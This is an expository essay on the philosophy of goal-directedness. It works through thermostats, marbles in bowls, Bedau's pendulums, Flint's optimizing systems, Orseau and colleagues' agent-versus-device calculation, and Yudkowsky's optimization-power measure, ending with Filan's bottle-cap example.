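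In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) thinks that we shouldn't credit thermostats with beliefs and desires. He proposes a unity condition, under which we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if this brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. His example of a creature that fails the condition is a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Each episode has the same kind of stimulus and movement, so we gain nothing by adding that the creature wants food.

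By contrast, an animal might get its food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. The situations in which it acts may have nothing in common except that the animal can do something in them to get food. Bennett also includes situations that merely resemble these, to allow for mistakes, such as when a frog-like animal snaps at a fly-sized piece of bark. The animal's movements may have nothing in common except that they tend to result in eating. We can't describe this pattern without mentioning food, and Bennett thinks this entitles us to say the animal is after food.

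A plain thermostat clearly fails Bennett's condition, because it has only one response, closing a switch, to one kind of input, a temperature below the setting. Dennett's improved thermostat would pass, because shivering people, spoken complaints and a calendar in Winnipeg have little in common apart from what they indicate about the cold. Bennett and Dennett therefore agree about the clear cases but disagree about the simplest ones. Bennett's condition is also a matter of degree, but he holds that some things don't meet it at all.

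### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the informal comparison between goal-based and mechanical explanations into a calculation. An observer sees only a system's inputs and outputs and has to judge whether it is an agent or a device. Describing the system as a device means stating directly which outputs it gives, or with what probability, after each history of inputs and outputs. Describing it as an agent means stating a utility function, then working out which outputs would best serve that function in the given environment.

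The observer doesn't know in advance which device or agent the system might be, so Orseau and colleagues combine many candidates of each type into a mixture. The device mixture, M<sub>d</sub>, multiplies the probability that each possible device would have produced the observed outputs by a prior weight for that device, then adds up the results. The agent mixture, M<sub>g</sub>, does the same for possible goals. Its agents usually choose one of the best actions for their goal but sometimes choose another, and the calculation averages over every possible error rate.

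If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>d</sub> + M<sub>g</sub>).

Orseau and colleagues applied the idea informally to a falling stone. We could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, when a straight line or a spiral would also get it there. Newton's laws give us the parabola directly, so a stone is a device. A thermostat is on the edge. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes a device, and "keep the temperature close to the setting" describes an agent. The two descriptions are about equally simple. (They thought that AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead, strongly invites an explanation by its goal.)

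In the grid world used for the full calculation, a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. The device mixture predicts the next move using only what is in the cell in front of the triangle and which way the triangle last moved. There are six kinds of cell and four directions, so there are 24 contexts. In a new context, the mixture gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. Once the triangle has made a move in that context, the mixture gives the same move a probability of 2/5 the next time the context comes up, and 1/2 the time after that if the triangle repeats it. Repetitive behaviour therefore soon becomes easy to predict. The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon.

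The scores below are negative log likelihoods. An account that gives the observed moves a probability of p scores −ln p, so a lower score means a better prediction. The odds in the last column are calculated from the difference between the two scores.

| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | About 290 million to 1 for device |
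| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | About 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |

For the straight path, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. Since e^6.85 is about 944, the observed moves are about 944 times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. With equal priors, the probability that the triangle is an agent is 944/945, or about 99.9%.

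The detour to the blue balloon is encouraging for anyone who wants clumsy goal pursuit to count. The triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed, but the balloon was hard to reach, and a device that sees only the next cell would have been unlikely to get there by that route. (Orseau and colleagues also handled a triangle that changes goals halfway, by letting the agent mixture switch.)

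The result for the wall-follower is less convincing than its enormous odds suggest, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals in the agent mixture. The calculation shows only that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but reply that a simple rule about turning at walls removes the temptation. If the mixture contained only balloon goals, the same calculation would classify every thermostat as a device, because a thermostat's behavior isn't directed at balloons.

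The random walk shows another limitation. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either mixture. Neither account explains the behaviour, yet the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. Because the two probabilities must add up to one, the formula can't show that both accounts are bad. Anyone using the method should look at the scores as well as the probability.

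### What the priors decide

The assumption that agents and devices are equally likely to begin with is convenient. Suppose we instead think that only one system in a thousand is an agent. The evidence from the straight path still favours an agent by 944 to 1, but the prior odds are now 999 to 1 against, so the probability of an agent drops from 99.9% to just under 49%. The result for the circling triangle hardly depends on the prior, because no reasonable prior would outweigh odds of 290 million to 1.

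For most systems, we can reduce the influence of the prior by watching for longer, but this doesn't help with a thermostat that works normally. "Start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" predict exactly the same switching. Each new observation supports both equally, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent stays at its prior value.

The starting point then depends on how we weigh simplicity. A common method in information theory is to write each description as a computer program and halve its weight for every additional bit of length. Suppose the device rule takes 40 bits and the goal takes 38. The goal then gets four times the weight, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 80%. In another programming language the lengths might be reversed, which would make the probability 20%. The thermostat is a borderline case in the precise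 sense that the answer depends on the choice of description language, which has nothing to do with thermostats.

Orseau and colleagues found further difficulties in choosing a prior over devices in general. If any program can count as a device, one such program is an interpreter that takes a goal as input and computes how to achieve it. Any agent can then be described as a device by adding the length of the interpreter to the description, which limits how strongly behaviour can favour the agent description.

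They considered avoiding this with a prior that also penalizes programs for running slowly. But the framework doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so this prior would put a device that imitates an agent at a disadvantage, and everything may then look like an agent. They suggest penalizing goals more heavily, for instance by counting the length of each goal twice. It is legitimate to adjust a definition to fit clear cases, but those cases then can't serve as independent evidence that the definition is correct.

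### Someone who can compute the behaviour

If the comparison depends on what the observer knows, obtaining a system's source code could change whether the system counts as goal-directed. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, considers this a reason to reject such definitions altogether. Whether a chess program is trying to win shouldn't depend on how fast the observer's computer is.

Dennett had anticipated a version of this. He agrees that it would be intolerable if something were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from that of a cleverer observer. In reply, he imagines Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do from the motions of particles, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. A Martian watches a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predicts each movement of the broker's fingers and each vibration of the vocal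 cords. But countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't notice this has missed a real pattern. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is a matter of objective fact.

This answer works well for stockbrokers, and a modest version of it works for thermostats. The engineer can explain each click of the switch, but it is also true that the room would have ended up at about the same temperature if someone had opened a window, drawn the curtains or invited ten guests. Nothing similar is true of a rock, which stays in its new position if we move it two metres.

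Whether Filan's objection defeats the formula in *Agents and Devices* depends on the prior. An observer who has read a program might give it all the weight in the device mixture. If the program has no randomness, this mixture will predict every output with certainty, and no goal-based account can do better. The probability that the program is an agent can then never exceed one half, and it falls with every move that the goal does not fully determine. Filan's objection therefore succeeds against the formula with this prior. Orseau and colleagues accept such consequences, since they describe their probability as subjective and dependent on what the observer knows.

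The objection fails if the weights depend only on the length of the description. A long chess program then counts as a complex explanation whether or not anyone has read it, and "it plays to win" counts as a simple one, even if the observer buys a faster computer. This version gives a stable answer but is less realistic about observers. It also needs behaviour to analyse, whereas Filan would like to find out whether a program optimizes anything by reading it before running it.

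Even a stable answer depends on the choice of language and prior. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises Dennett as holding that no observer-independent fact makes something an agent, but that there is a fact about how well the intentional stance models it from a given observer's point of view. Abel and colleagues extend the point to every part of agency. Before we can judge a thermostat, we have to decide whether the system includes the boiler or only the box on the wall, which variables to use in tracing cause and effect, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame and argue that agency exists only relative to one.

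Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency were relative to a reference frame, it would belong to the observer's perspective instead of the system. This objection is too quick, because a car's speed is also relative to a frame, yet we still attribute it to the car. However, physicists know how to convert speeds from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which principles for choosing an agent's frame are defensible.

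### Whose goal is it?

Many people who accept that a thermostat behaves as if it had a goal would add that the goal isn't really its own. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) develops this into a theory. A user or designer assigns a thermostat its function, as with a hammer, while an organism's parts have functions because they help maintain the organism and the processes that produce those parts. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, but on this theory their standards for success or failure have different origins. If we credit a system with agency whenever an observer can name a state it seems to prefer, we lose the distinction between standards that come from within the system and standards that someone has imposed on it.

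One reply is that all goals come from elsewhere. According to Bennett, Dennett holds that a machine has desires only because of what its owners want it for, and that animals have them only because of what natural selection selected their features for. If so, a thermostat gets its goal from an engineer and we get ours from evolution, so we can't deny that the thermostat has a goal just because that goal came from elsewhere.

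Bennett doesn't believe that evolution plays this role, and points out that people explained each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone thought of the theory of evolution. In his view, we can have good reason to attribute a desire to an animal without knowing how it came to be that way. The attribution depends on how the animal behaves in its actual environment and how it would behave in others. Bennett still excludes the thermostat, but because its behaviour is too simple, not because of its origin.

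We can also distinguish the thermostat's goal from its owner's by holding a candle under the sensor. The thermostat will turn off the heating and leave it off while the room gets colder. If its goal were a warm room, like its owner's, it would turn the heating on. Its behavior fits the goal of keeping the sensor near the set temperature. The designer's goal explains why the thermostat exists, but we need a different goal to predict what it will do next.

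López-Díaz and Gershenson define goal-directedness as maintaining whatever keeps a system viable. By that definition, a thermostat has no goal. They are right that it has nothing at stake, since it doesn't repair itself and a cold house does it no harm. But the definition also excludes chess engines, which don't maintain themselves either, so this theory of organisms, like Barandiaran and Rama's, makes a poor general definition.

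### Reacting and choosing

Another objection is that a thermostat merely reacts. Kagan and colleagues say that it lacks the internal dynamics to evaluate alternatives, and that most people intuitively wouldn't call it a true agent, even though modern thermostats use quite sophisticated control algorithms. They also distrust behavioural tests in general, since the best poker player can lose with bad cards.

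Kagan and colleagues propose a test that sorts systems into three classes by how they process information. Class I systems have no memory and turn inputs directly into outputs, so that, apart from noise, one could work out the input from the output. Class II systems transform information irreversibly and may have memory, but they always follow the same rule. A Class III system's own activity changes the rule it follows. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though a Class III system need not be one.

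Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is just the engineering term for control that switches something fully on or off. By their own definitions, both probably belong in Class II, because knowing that the heating is on doesn't tell us whether the room is at 5 degrees or 15. The mistake doesn't affect their verdict, since neither thermostat changes its own rule. A thermostat that learned a household's habits and adjusted itself to them would meet the condition, so they exclude only the familiar kind of thermostat.

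*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) denies that a robot following a preset path is an agent, because someone specified its actions in advance and it doesn't generate them as it pursues a goal. On this view, an agent must have something that generates policies, rather than only following instructions as an ordinary program does. A thermostat comes slightly closer to agency than this robot because it responds to what happens, running the boiler for longer if someone leaves a window open. But its rule is also fixed, and it can't generate a new one when that rule stops working.

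Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and a capacity to weigh what matters in the present situation and why. A system that lacks any of them is not an agent, however capable it is. A thermostat has feedback and rudimentary perception, but it does not qualify because it cannot weigh one concern against another. Having a goal set from outside does not disqualify it, since in this theory even an autonomous agent may have received its goals that way.

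These are reasonable accounts of agency, and a thermostat is a poor agent by any of them, but goal-directedness requires less than agency does. In the definition Abel and colleagues use, an agent must have a goal, and must also have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, and adapt its behaviour. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that not every goal-directed system is an agent, even though their definition of goal-directedness excludes thermostats. So a thermostat's inability to consider alternatives shows that it isn't an agent, but it could still have a goal.

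The older standard for goals came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. As Ferreira recounts, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow showed that a system can be goal-directed just by sensing a difference between its current state and a target and acting to reduce it. A thermostat does this and a rock doesn't. Ferreira objects that feedback doesn't explain how a system with several possible targets comes to treat one as important. That is a serious gap in a theory of personal assistants, but it doesn't affect the thermostat case because a thermostat has only one target.

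## Is a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl pursuing a goal?

Unlike a rock, a thermostat corrects disturbances, and in a way, so does a marble in a bowl. Wherever we let go of it, it ends up at the bottom, and if we push it up the side, it rolls back. Hardly anyone thinks the marble is trying to get there, but several well-known definitions imply that it is, because they equate pursuing a goal with a pattern of behaviour that the marble shows.

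### Purpose as feedback

The oldest of these definitions grew out of wartime engineering. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose as closing the gap between how things are and how they should be.

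Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies. A clock doesn't, although someone designed it for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed towards any final condition. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, where the remaining distance from the goal (the error) guides what the object does next. A snake striking at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is too fast for the snake to correct partway.

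On this account, a goal-directed machine can fail to reach its goal. A machine that turns towards a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot by more, and finally miss the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare the machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths, until the water spills.

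"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) excludes the ball before it considers feedback. Only "active" behaviour can be purposeful, and behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. The ball gets its energy from whoever lifted it, so it is passive, like a thrown stone. But the paper also classes a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the energy comes from the air. A vulture gliding down to a carcass would then have no purpose, which is a clear false negative. Rosenblueth and Wiener don't seem to have kept to the restriction. Tugby notes that by 1950 they were giving a magnetic compass as an example of something goal-directed, and a compass needle has no more energy of its own than the ball has.

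### Many routes to one end

Other philosophers left energy out of it and concentrated on the pattern of behaviour. The two conditions they settled on, as Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, states them, are these:

- **Plasticity:** the system achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- **Persistence:** if something disturbs the system, within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on its way to the outcome.

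A falcon shows both, since it will reach its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course if the prey moves. Richard Braithwaite, who made plasticity central in 1953, counted different surroundings as different starting positions, so a system is more plastic if it can reach its goal in more kinds of environment.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, turned this into a formal test. It applies to a system in some state G that depends on several of the system's parts. Suppose one part changes in a way that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed the same. The system is goal-directed towards G if the other parts then change so that it stays in G or returns to it. In Nagel's favourite example, G is the state in which blood is about 90% water. Drinking a lot would by itself raise that percentage, but your kidneys remove water faster and your muscles release less. The wider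 the range of changes a system can compensate for, the more goal-directed it is.

A marble in a bowl passes both tests. So does a damped pendulum, which returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls things that tend towards a steady state "equilibrium systems", and he calls the task of excluding the ones without goals "the equilibrium problem". Nagel thought that if we included them all, "goal-directed" would apply to nearly every process and be uninformative. Bedau adds that we would also assign the wrong goals to faulty systems. If diseased kidneys held the blood at 80% water, 80% would count as their goal.

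Whether a system has a goal doesn't seem to depend on anyone's interest in its end state. There are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and caring deeply about a marble doesn't give it a goal.

### Bedau's pendulums

Nagel's own remedy, taken from the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff, was to require that the variables governing the system be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one variable at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. Nagel didn't make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau considers the possibilities and argues that each fails.

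A definition of goal-directedness that requires at least two independent variables of any sort excludes an ideal pendulum. But it includes a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with temperature, because neither gravity nor temperature determines the other. It also includes most real pendulums, since air resistance and wear affect them too.

Temperature doesn't push the bob back to the middle, though, so we could require two independent restoring forces, which the blood system has in the kidneys and the muscles. Bedau's counterexample is a steel bob hanging above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism both pull it back, but it is no closer to having a goal. The requirement also looks too strict, since a missile that steers with a single rudder would fail it. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude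 the blood system, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water in the blood and not to each other.

Another reading is that the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces. They aren't independent in a pendulum, because the laws of motion make them balance. But they also balance in any goal-directed system that works properly, since persistence means that the restoring forces balance the disturbing ones.

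Nagel therefore allowed for the balance if the system itself brings it about. His example was the Watt governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so let in less steam. If the governor is disconnected, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, so the two are connected only by how the machine was built, not by a law of nature. Bedau replies that shattering the bowl would also remove the marble's ability to return, so that ability depends on how the system is put together too. He seems to be right, since a marble on a flat table stays wherever we push it, although the laws of nature are the same there as in the bowl.

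The remaining idea is that the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau accepts that this excludes the marble and includes woodpeckers and guided missiles. He then gives a counterexample in which a steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. He also couples this system to another pendulum. The system still has no goal, even though its causal connections are complicated.

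These examples show that complexity alone is not enough, but the added parts are mostly in the wrong place. The traffic on the bridge doesn't depend on where the bob is, so it can't help correct the bob's position. A definition that requires negative feedback would be harder to defeat this way. Bedau mentions such definitions only in a note, where he states that similar conclusions apply. Tugby thinks a ball in a bowl clearly isn't a feedback mechanism, since feedback mechanisms have something like a sensor.

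Whether the marble has feedback depends on how we define it. In a smooth round bowl of radius R, a marble that slides back from a small distance x has an acceleration of roughly

a = −(g/R)x,

where g is the strength of gravity. The further the marble is from the bottom, the harder it accelerates back. An engineer could build a controller that follows exactly this formula, by measuring x and pushing in proportion. If negative feedback means only that the error determines the correction, the marble has it.

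Unlike the marble, the controller has one part that registers the error and another that acts on it. If we cut the wire between them, each would still do its own job. The marble's lack of separate parts seems a better reason to exclude it than its lack of energy, because requiring separate parts doesn't also exclude the vulture, which has eyes to register the error. The drawback is that the definition is no longer purely behavioural, as we have to look inside the system to apply it.

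### Good for whom?

Bedau draws a different conclusion from the pendulums. He thinks that they lack value: an equilibrium system has no goal if keeping its equilibrium does nobody and nothing any good. For X to be good for Y, Y must have interests of its own, regardless of what anyone else wants from it, and X must promote those interests or be part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense. It isn't good for the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex would vanish without it, because a vortex can't be better or worse off. (Sehon excludes the rock for much the same reason.)

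Bedau tests the proposal by imagining two cases in which the marble has a use. In the first, a creature has an organ in which a marble-like object rolls in a bowl-like hollow, and the creature keeps its balance as long as the object stays at the bottom. In the second, people measure how stable a surface is by standing a bowl with a marble in it on the surface. The marble moves just as it did before, but it now makes sense to speak of functions and goals. Being part of a larger system isn't enough by itself, since a solar system full of moons and rings might contain an equilibrium system even though nothing in it has a goal.

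In these examples, however, the marble gains a function rather than a goal. A coat peg also has a function when we use it, as Tugby points out, but it doesn't have a goal. Bedau himself describes the organ as part of a goal-directed system, the one that keeps the creature balanced. So value may explain how a marble can be *for* something without explaining what it is to pursue a goal.

It is also doubtful that every goal-directed system has to do some good. Tugby mentions a case from Rosenblueth and Wiener in which a weapon hunts down innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. Suppose that it follows them round corners and that nobody benefits. Bedau concedes in a note that the behaviour needn't have real value, because it may be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended it to be valuable. But the designer wanted to kill enemies. If that intention determines the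 weapon's goal, Bedau's theory makes a wrong-goal error. If it doesn't, the theory implies that the weapon has no goal, which is probably wrong, since the weapon follows people wherever they run.

### Looking for something that isn't there

Unlike the bottom of the bowl, many goals never exist. For example, a chemist may spend years searching for a nonexistent element. No route leads to such a goal, so the search can't be plastic in the required sense, and no signals can come from the goal, so there can't be feedback from it. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor called the 1943 paper highly original and provocative, but by 1950 he had also raised the problem of missing goals against it.

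The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a related difficulty, the problem of multiple goals. When a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, we would say it is waiting for a mouse. But if we go only by what happens, the crouching fits many other goals equally well, such as catching a bird.

Tugby explains why the obvious repair, considering what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, is harder than it looks. If the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse came out, the cat would ignore the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. We can try to fix this by supposing that the cat's state of mind stays the same for long enough to finish the hunt, but something outside the cat might still get in its way. We could never list every possible obstacle, and if we define an obstacle as anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, we are saying only that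 the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

Scheffler also pointed out that the cat would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the test seems to show that it was waiting for cream. It helps to ask why the cat is there. It wouldn't be crouching in front of that hole if it had never noticed any sign of mice, whereas the absence of cream makes no difference. We can sometimes also learn from what happens afterwards. Tugby describes a bird of prey that regularly wounds its prey without killing it, which suggests that wounding is the goal. If the bird attacks the wounded animal again, we have good reason to think that it wanted more than to wound it.

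Tugby doubts that any such analysis will be free of counterexamples, and explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of certain systems, a kind of power that explains how they would behave but doesn't reduce to that behavior. This may be true, but it doesn't help us find out whether the marble has that property.

The philosopher Fred Adams preferred to look for a representation of the goal inside the system. A representation can stand for something that doesn't exist, which explains how a system can pursue a goal that doesn't exist. Adams counted the position of a thermostat's dial as a representation of the target temperature. Tugby finds it hard to believe that a dial literally represents anything to a thermostat, which has nothing like a mind. Still, the dial does part of what we would expect a representation to do, since turning it makes the thermostat work towards a different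 temperature, whereas a marble in a bowl has nothing like a dial.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, revives the behavioural approach with ideas from dynamical systems theory. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, to one in a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it along the way. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. For example, a sealed chamber containing a team of builders, food, materials and a blueprint tends, as a whole, towards containing a house, even if someone knocks down a wall during the night.

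A simple program for finding the square root of 2 behaves similarly. It starts with a guess x and adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. At each step it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from the guess. From a guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. If we change the guess to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84 and the next guess is 2.916, which is closer to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such an intervention. The basin is much smaller than Flint takes it to be, which is every number that the computer can store. From −1 the program moves towards the negative root, and from 0 it doesn't move at all, because the slope there is 0. From 30 it jumps to about −78 and then overshoots by more at every step.

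Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects:

- **Robustness:** how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large.
- **Duality:** how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that it optimizes.
- **Retargetability:** whether a microscopic change could turn the system into one that still optimizes, but for a different target.

| System | Is it optimizing? | What it recovers from | Separate engine? | Retargetable? |
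|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Weakly | Changes in its position or speed | No clear one | No |
| The same ball with a robot that wants it at the bottom | Strongly | Barriers and other obstacles as well | Yes, the robot | Yes |
| Billiard balls in motion | No | Nothing | – | – |
| Satellite in orbit | No | Nothing | – | – |
| Tree | Yes | Loss of leaves and branches, or even its trunk | No | Only with difficulty |

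The billiard balls come to rest, but if we move one while they are rolling, they will probably stop in different places, so no target survives the disturbance. A satellite that we nudge stays in its new orbit. Flint later lists a satellite among the systems that settle into a stable loop, but the first verdict is right. A pendulum without friction, which Bedau counts as an equilibrium system, would likewise keep its wider swing forever after a push. Without friction, the marble would also keep rolling up and down the sides of the bowl.

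In Flint's most interesting case, a tree, the target set consists of all the ways a full-grown tree can fill the available space. The basin includes every configuration that contains a viable tree, even if it is only a seed in the ground. If a branch is cut off, the tree still grows towards one of the shapes in the target set, but a different one. The DNA isn't a separate engine, because every cell has its own copy and DNA does nothing without the rest of the tree.

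Flint doesn't claim that all optimizing systems have goals in the ordinary sense. A tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, while a robot that moves a ball to a particular place is both. Accepting the ball in the bowl as a weak case is therefore consistent with Flint's view. But *The ground of optimization* doesn't explain what an optimizing system needs to be goal-directed. A reviewer of the essay complained about this and suggested that what's missing is learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer noted that runaway global warming would also be optimizing for higher temperatures by Flint's definition alone.

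### Could retargetability draw the line?

Retargetability looks like a promising criterion for excluding the ball from goal-directed systems. A microscopic change to the robot, such as flipping the sign of a calculation in its code, can make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley, and it will overcome obstacles as persistently as before. No microscopic change to the ball or the valley would make the ball go there. The tree is somewhere in between, since we would have to edit the genetic code in all its cells at once to make it grow leaves of another shape. These results match people's usual judgments surprisingly well, including their uncertainty about plants. Flint cautiously suggests that changes of this kind may point to something like the concept of an agent.

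Another pendulum, with a steel bob hanging between two electromagnets, shows that retargetability isn't sufficient for goal-directedness. A single bit in a computer's memory controls which magnet is on. Flipping the bit moves the bob's resting position from right to left, and the bob recovers from gusts of wind equally well in either position. This pendulum is retargetable, but it is no more goal-directed than the ones Bedau built.

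Retargetability is also not necessary for having a goal. A robot could store its goal in a thousand separate places and always follow the majority. A microscopic change to one copy would make no difference, so the robot would hardly be retargetable, yet it would pursue its goal at least as firmly as a robot with only one copy. If anything, retargetability measures how easily someone could take control of a system, which is a different matter from whether the system has a goal.

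Requiring a separate error signal works better for both examples. Nothing in the switched pendulum registers how far the bob is from its resting place, whereas both robots must detect where the ball is before they can move it.

### Letting the ball in

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to try to exclude the ball. Nagel already accepted that goal-directedness comes in degrees, so Tugby asks why we shouldn't say that the ball has a little of it and a homing missile has much more. The biologist Daniel McShea has built a theory around this answer, called field theory. *Teleology and function in non-living nature* (Babcock 2023) explains that, in this theory, a system is plastic and persistent because a larger field outside it directs it. A bacterium swims towards food because it is inside a chemical gradient that the food gives off, and it will find its way from anywhere in the gradient.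 For the ball, the field is gravity. Babcock calls the ball goal-directed, but "just barely". A rock falling straight down is even less goal-directed, and a hurricane is also goal-directed to some degree.

According to McShea, we resist this conclusion because we understand gravity too well. Aristotle, who didn't have Newton's laws, found it natural to say that rocks tend downwards. Babcock asks us to imagine that someone discovers a law that predicts the movements of bacteria almost perfectly. The bacteria would seem more mechanical to us, but they would still be seeking food. This is a good argument that a system can have a goal even if its behavior is predictable. It doesn't show that the ball ever had a goal, because Aristotle may have been wrong about rocks.

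The emphasis on external fields is also questionable. A grain of sand or a dead bacterium in the same chemical gradient will drift about without finding the food. The field is the same for all of them, so the difference must come from inside the living bacterium, which can detect the chemical and change how it swims.

Field theorists measure the degree of goal-directedness by how far a thing can stray from its path and still return to it. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, call this room for deviation "freedom" and illustrate it with a helium balloon drifting around a room. The balloon determines where its atoms are on average, but each atom can go anywhere inside it. They also think we speak of trying only where failure is possible. Squirrels eat most acorns, for example, and a lion misses the gazelle more often than not. A marble in a bowl practically never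 fails, so it rightly gets a low score.

But a scale of this kind needs to distinguish between kinds of deviation. Flint's robustness partly does this, because it depends on the kinds of disturbance as well as their size. If only size mattered, a boulder in a crater a kilometre wide would be far more goal-directed than a marble in a cereal bowl, and possibly more so than the bacterium.

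## Why is a bottle cap not an optimizer?

The definitions that count the marble as an optimizer are based on where a system ends up, while others are based on what difference the system makes. In the simplest version of the latter, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. The mouse that always runs to the cheese gets it more often than a mouse that moves at random, so it counts as optimizing for cheese.

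In 2018, Daniel Filan argued that such definitions are wrong. He wants a definition that we can check by reading the code, because engineers who use reinforcement learning to select a controller (a neural network that takes in observations and returns actions) may not know how it chooses those actions. The controller may itself be choosing them by how well they score on some metric, which has matched the intended reward so far but may stop matching it.

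### Counting bits

Filan put a well-known measure by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in the same family. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all the possible outcomes by how much a system would prefer them, then asks what share of them are at least as good as the one that happened. A smaller share means that the system hit a smaller target:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the actual one / all possible outcomes).

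*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the optimization power is −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others to happen by themselves, we can add up the probabilities of those two outcomes instead of counting them.

Optimization power compares the actual outcome with a random one, whereas the difference-making definition compares it with what would happen if a particular system were removed or scrambled. An optimization power score therefore doesn't show what caused the outcome. Someone who wins a lottery with a million tickets scores about 20 bits for buying one of them. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first button scores vastly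 more, although it is no harder to press.

Like Dennett with the lectern, Yudkowsky also allows talk of optimization only when there is no better description without it. If thirty coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence, we could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, which would give it 30 bits of optimization power. But it also takes 30 bits to write down what the mind supposedly wanted, so we have gained nothing. The condition is typically met when we can predict the result but not the steps. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict a single turn.

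### The cap and the liver

If the cap on a bottle of water were missing, loose or punctured, the water would evaporate, or spill when someone knocked the bottle over. The cap makes a big difference to how much water stays in the bottle, so the difference-making definition implies that it is optimizing for this. Filan argues that the cap is just a rigid object, and that the optimizer was whoever designed it. He gives Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, between half and all of the credit for the example, which came up in a conversation between them.

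Without Yudkowsky's extra condition, optimization power gives an even stranger result. A half-litre bottle takes up one eighty-thousandth of a room of 40 cubic metres. If each water molecule could equally well have been anywhere in the room, keeping it in the bottle counts as log₂ 80,000, or about 16, bits of optimization. The bottle holds more than ten trillion trillion molecules, so the cap's total is more than 160 trillion trillion bits.

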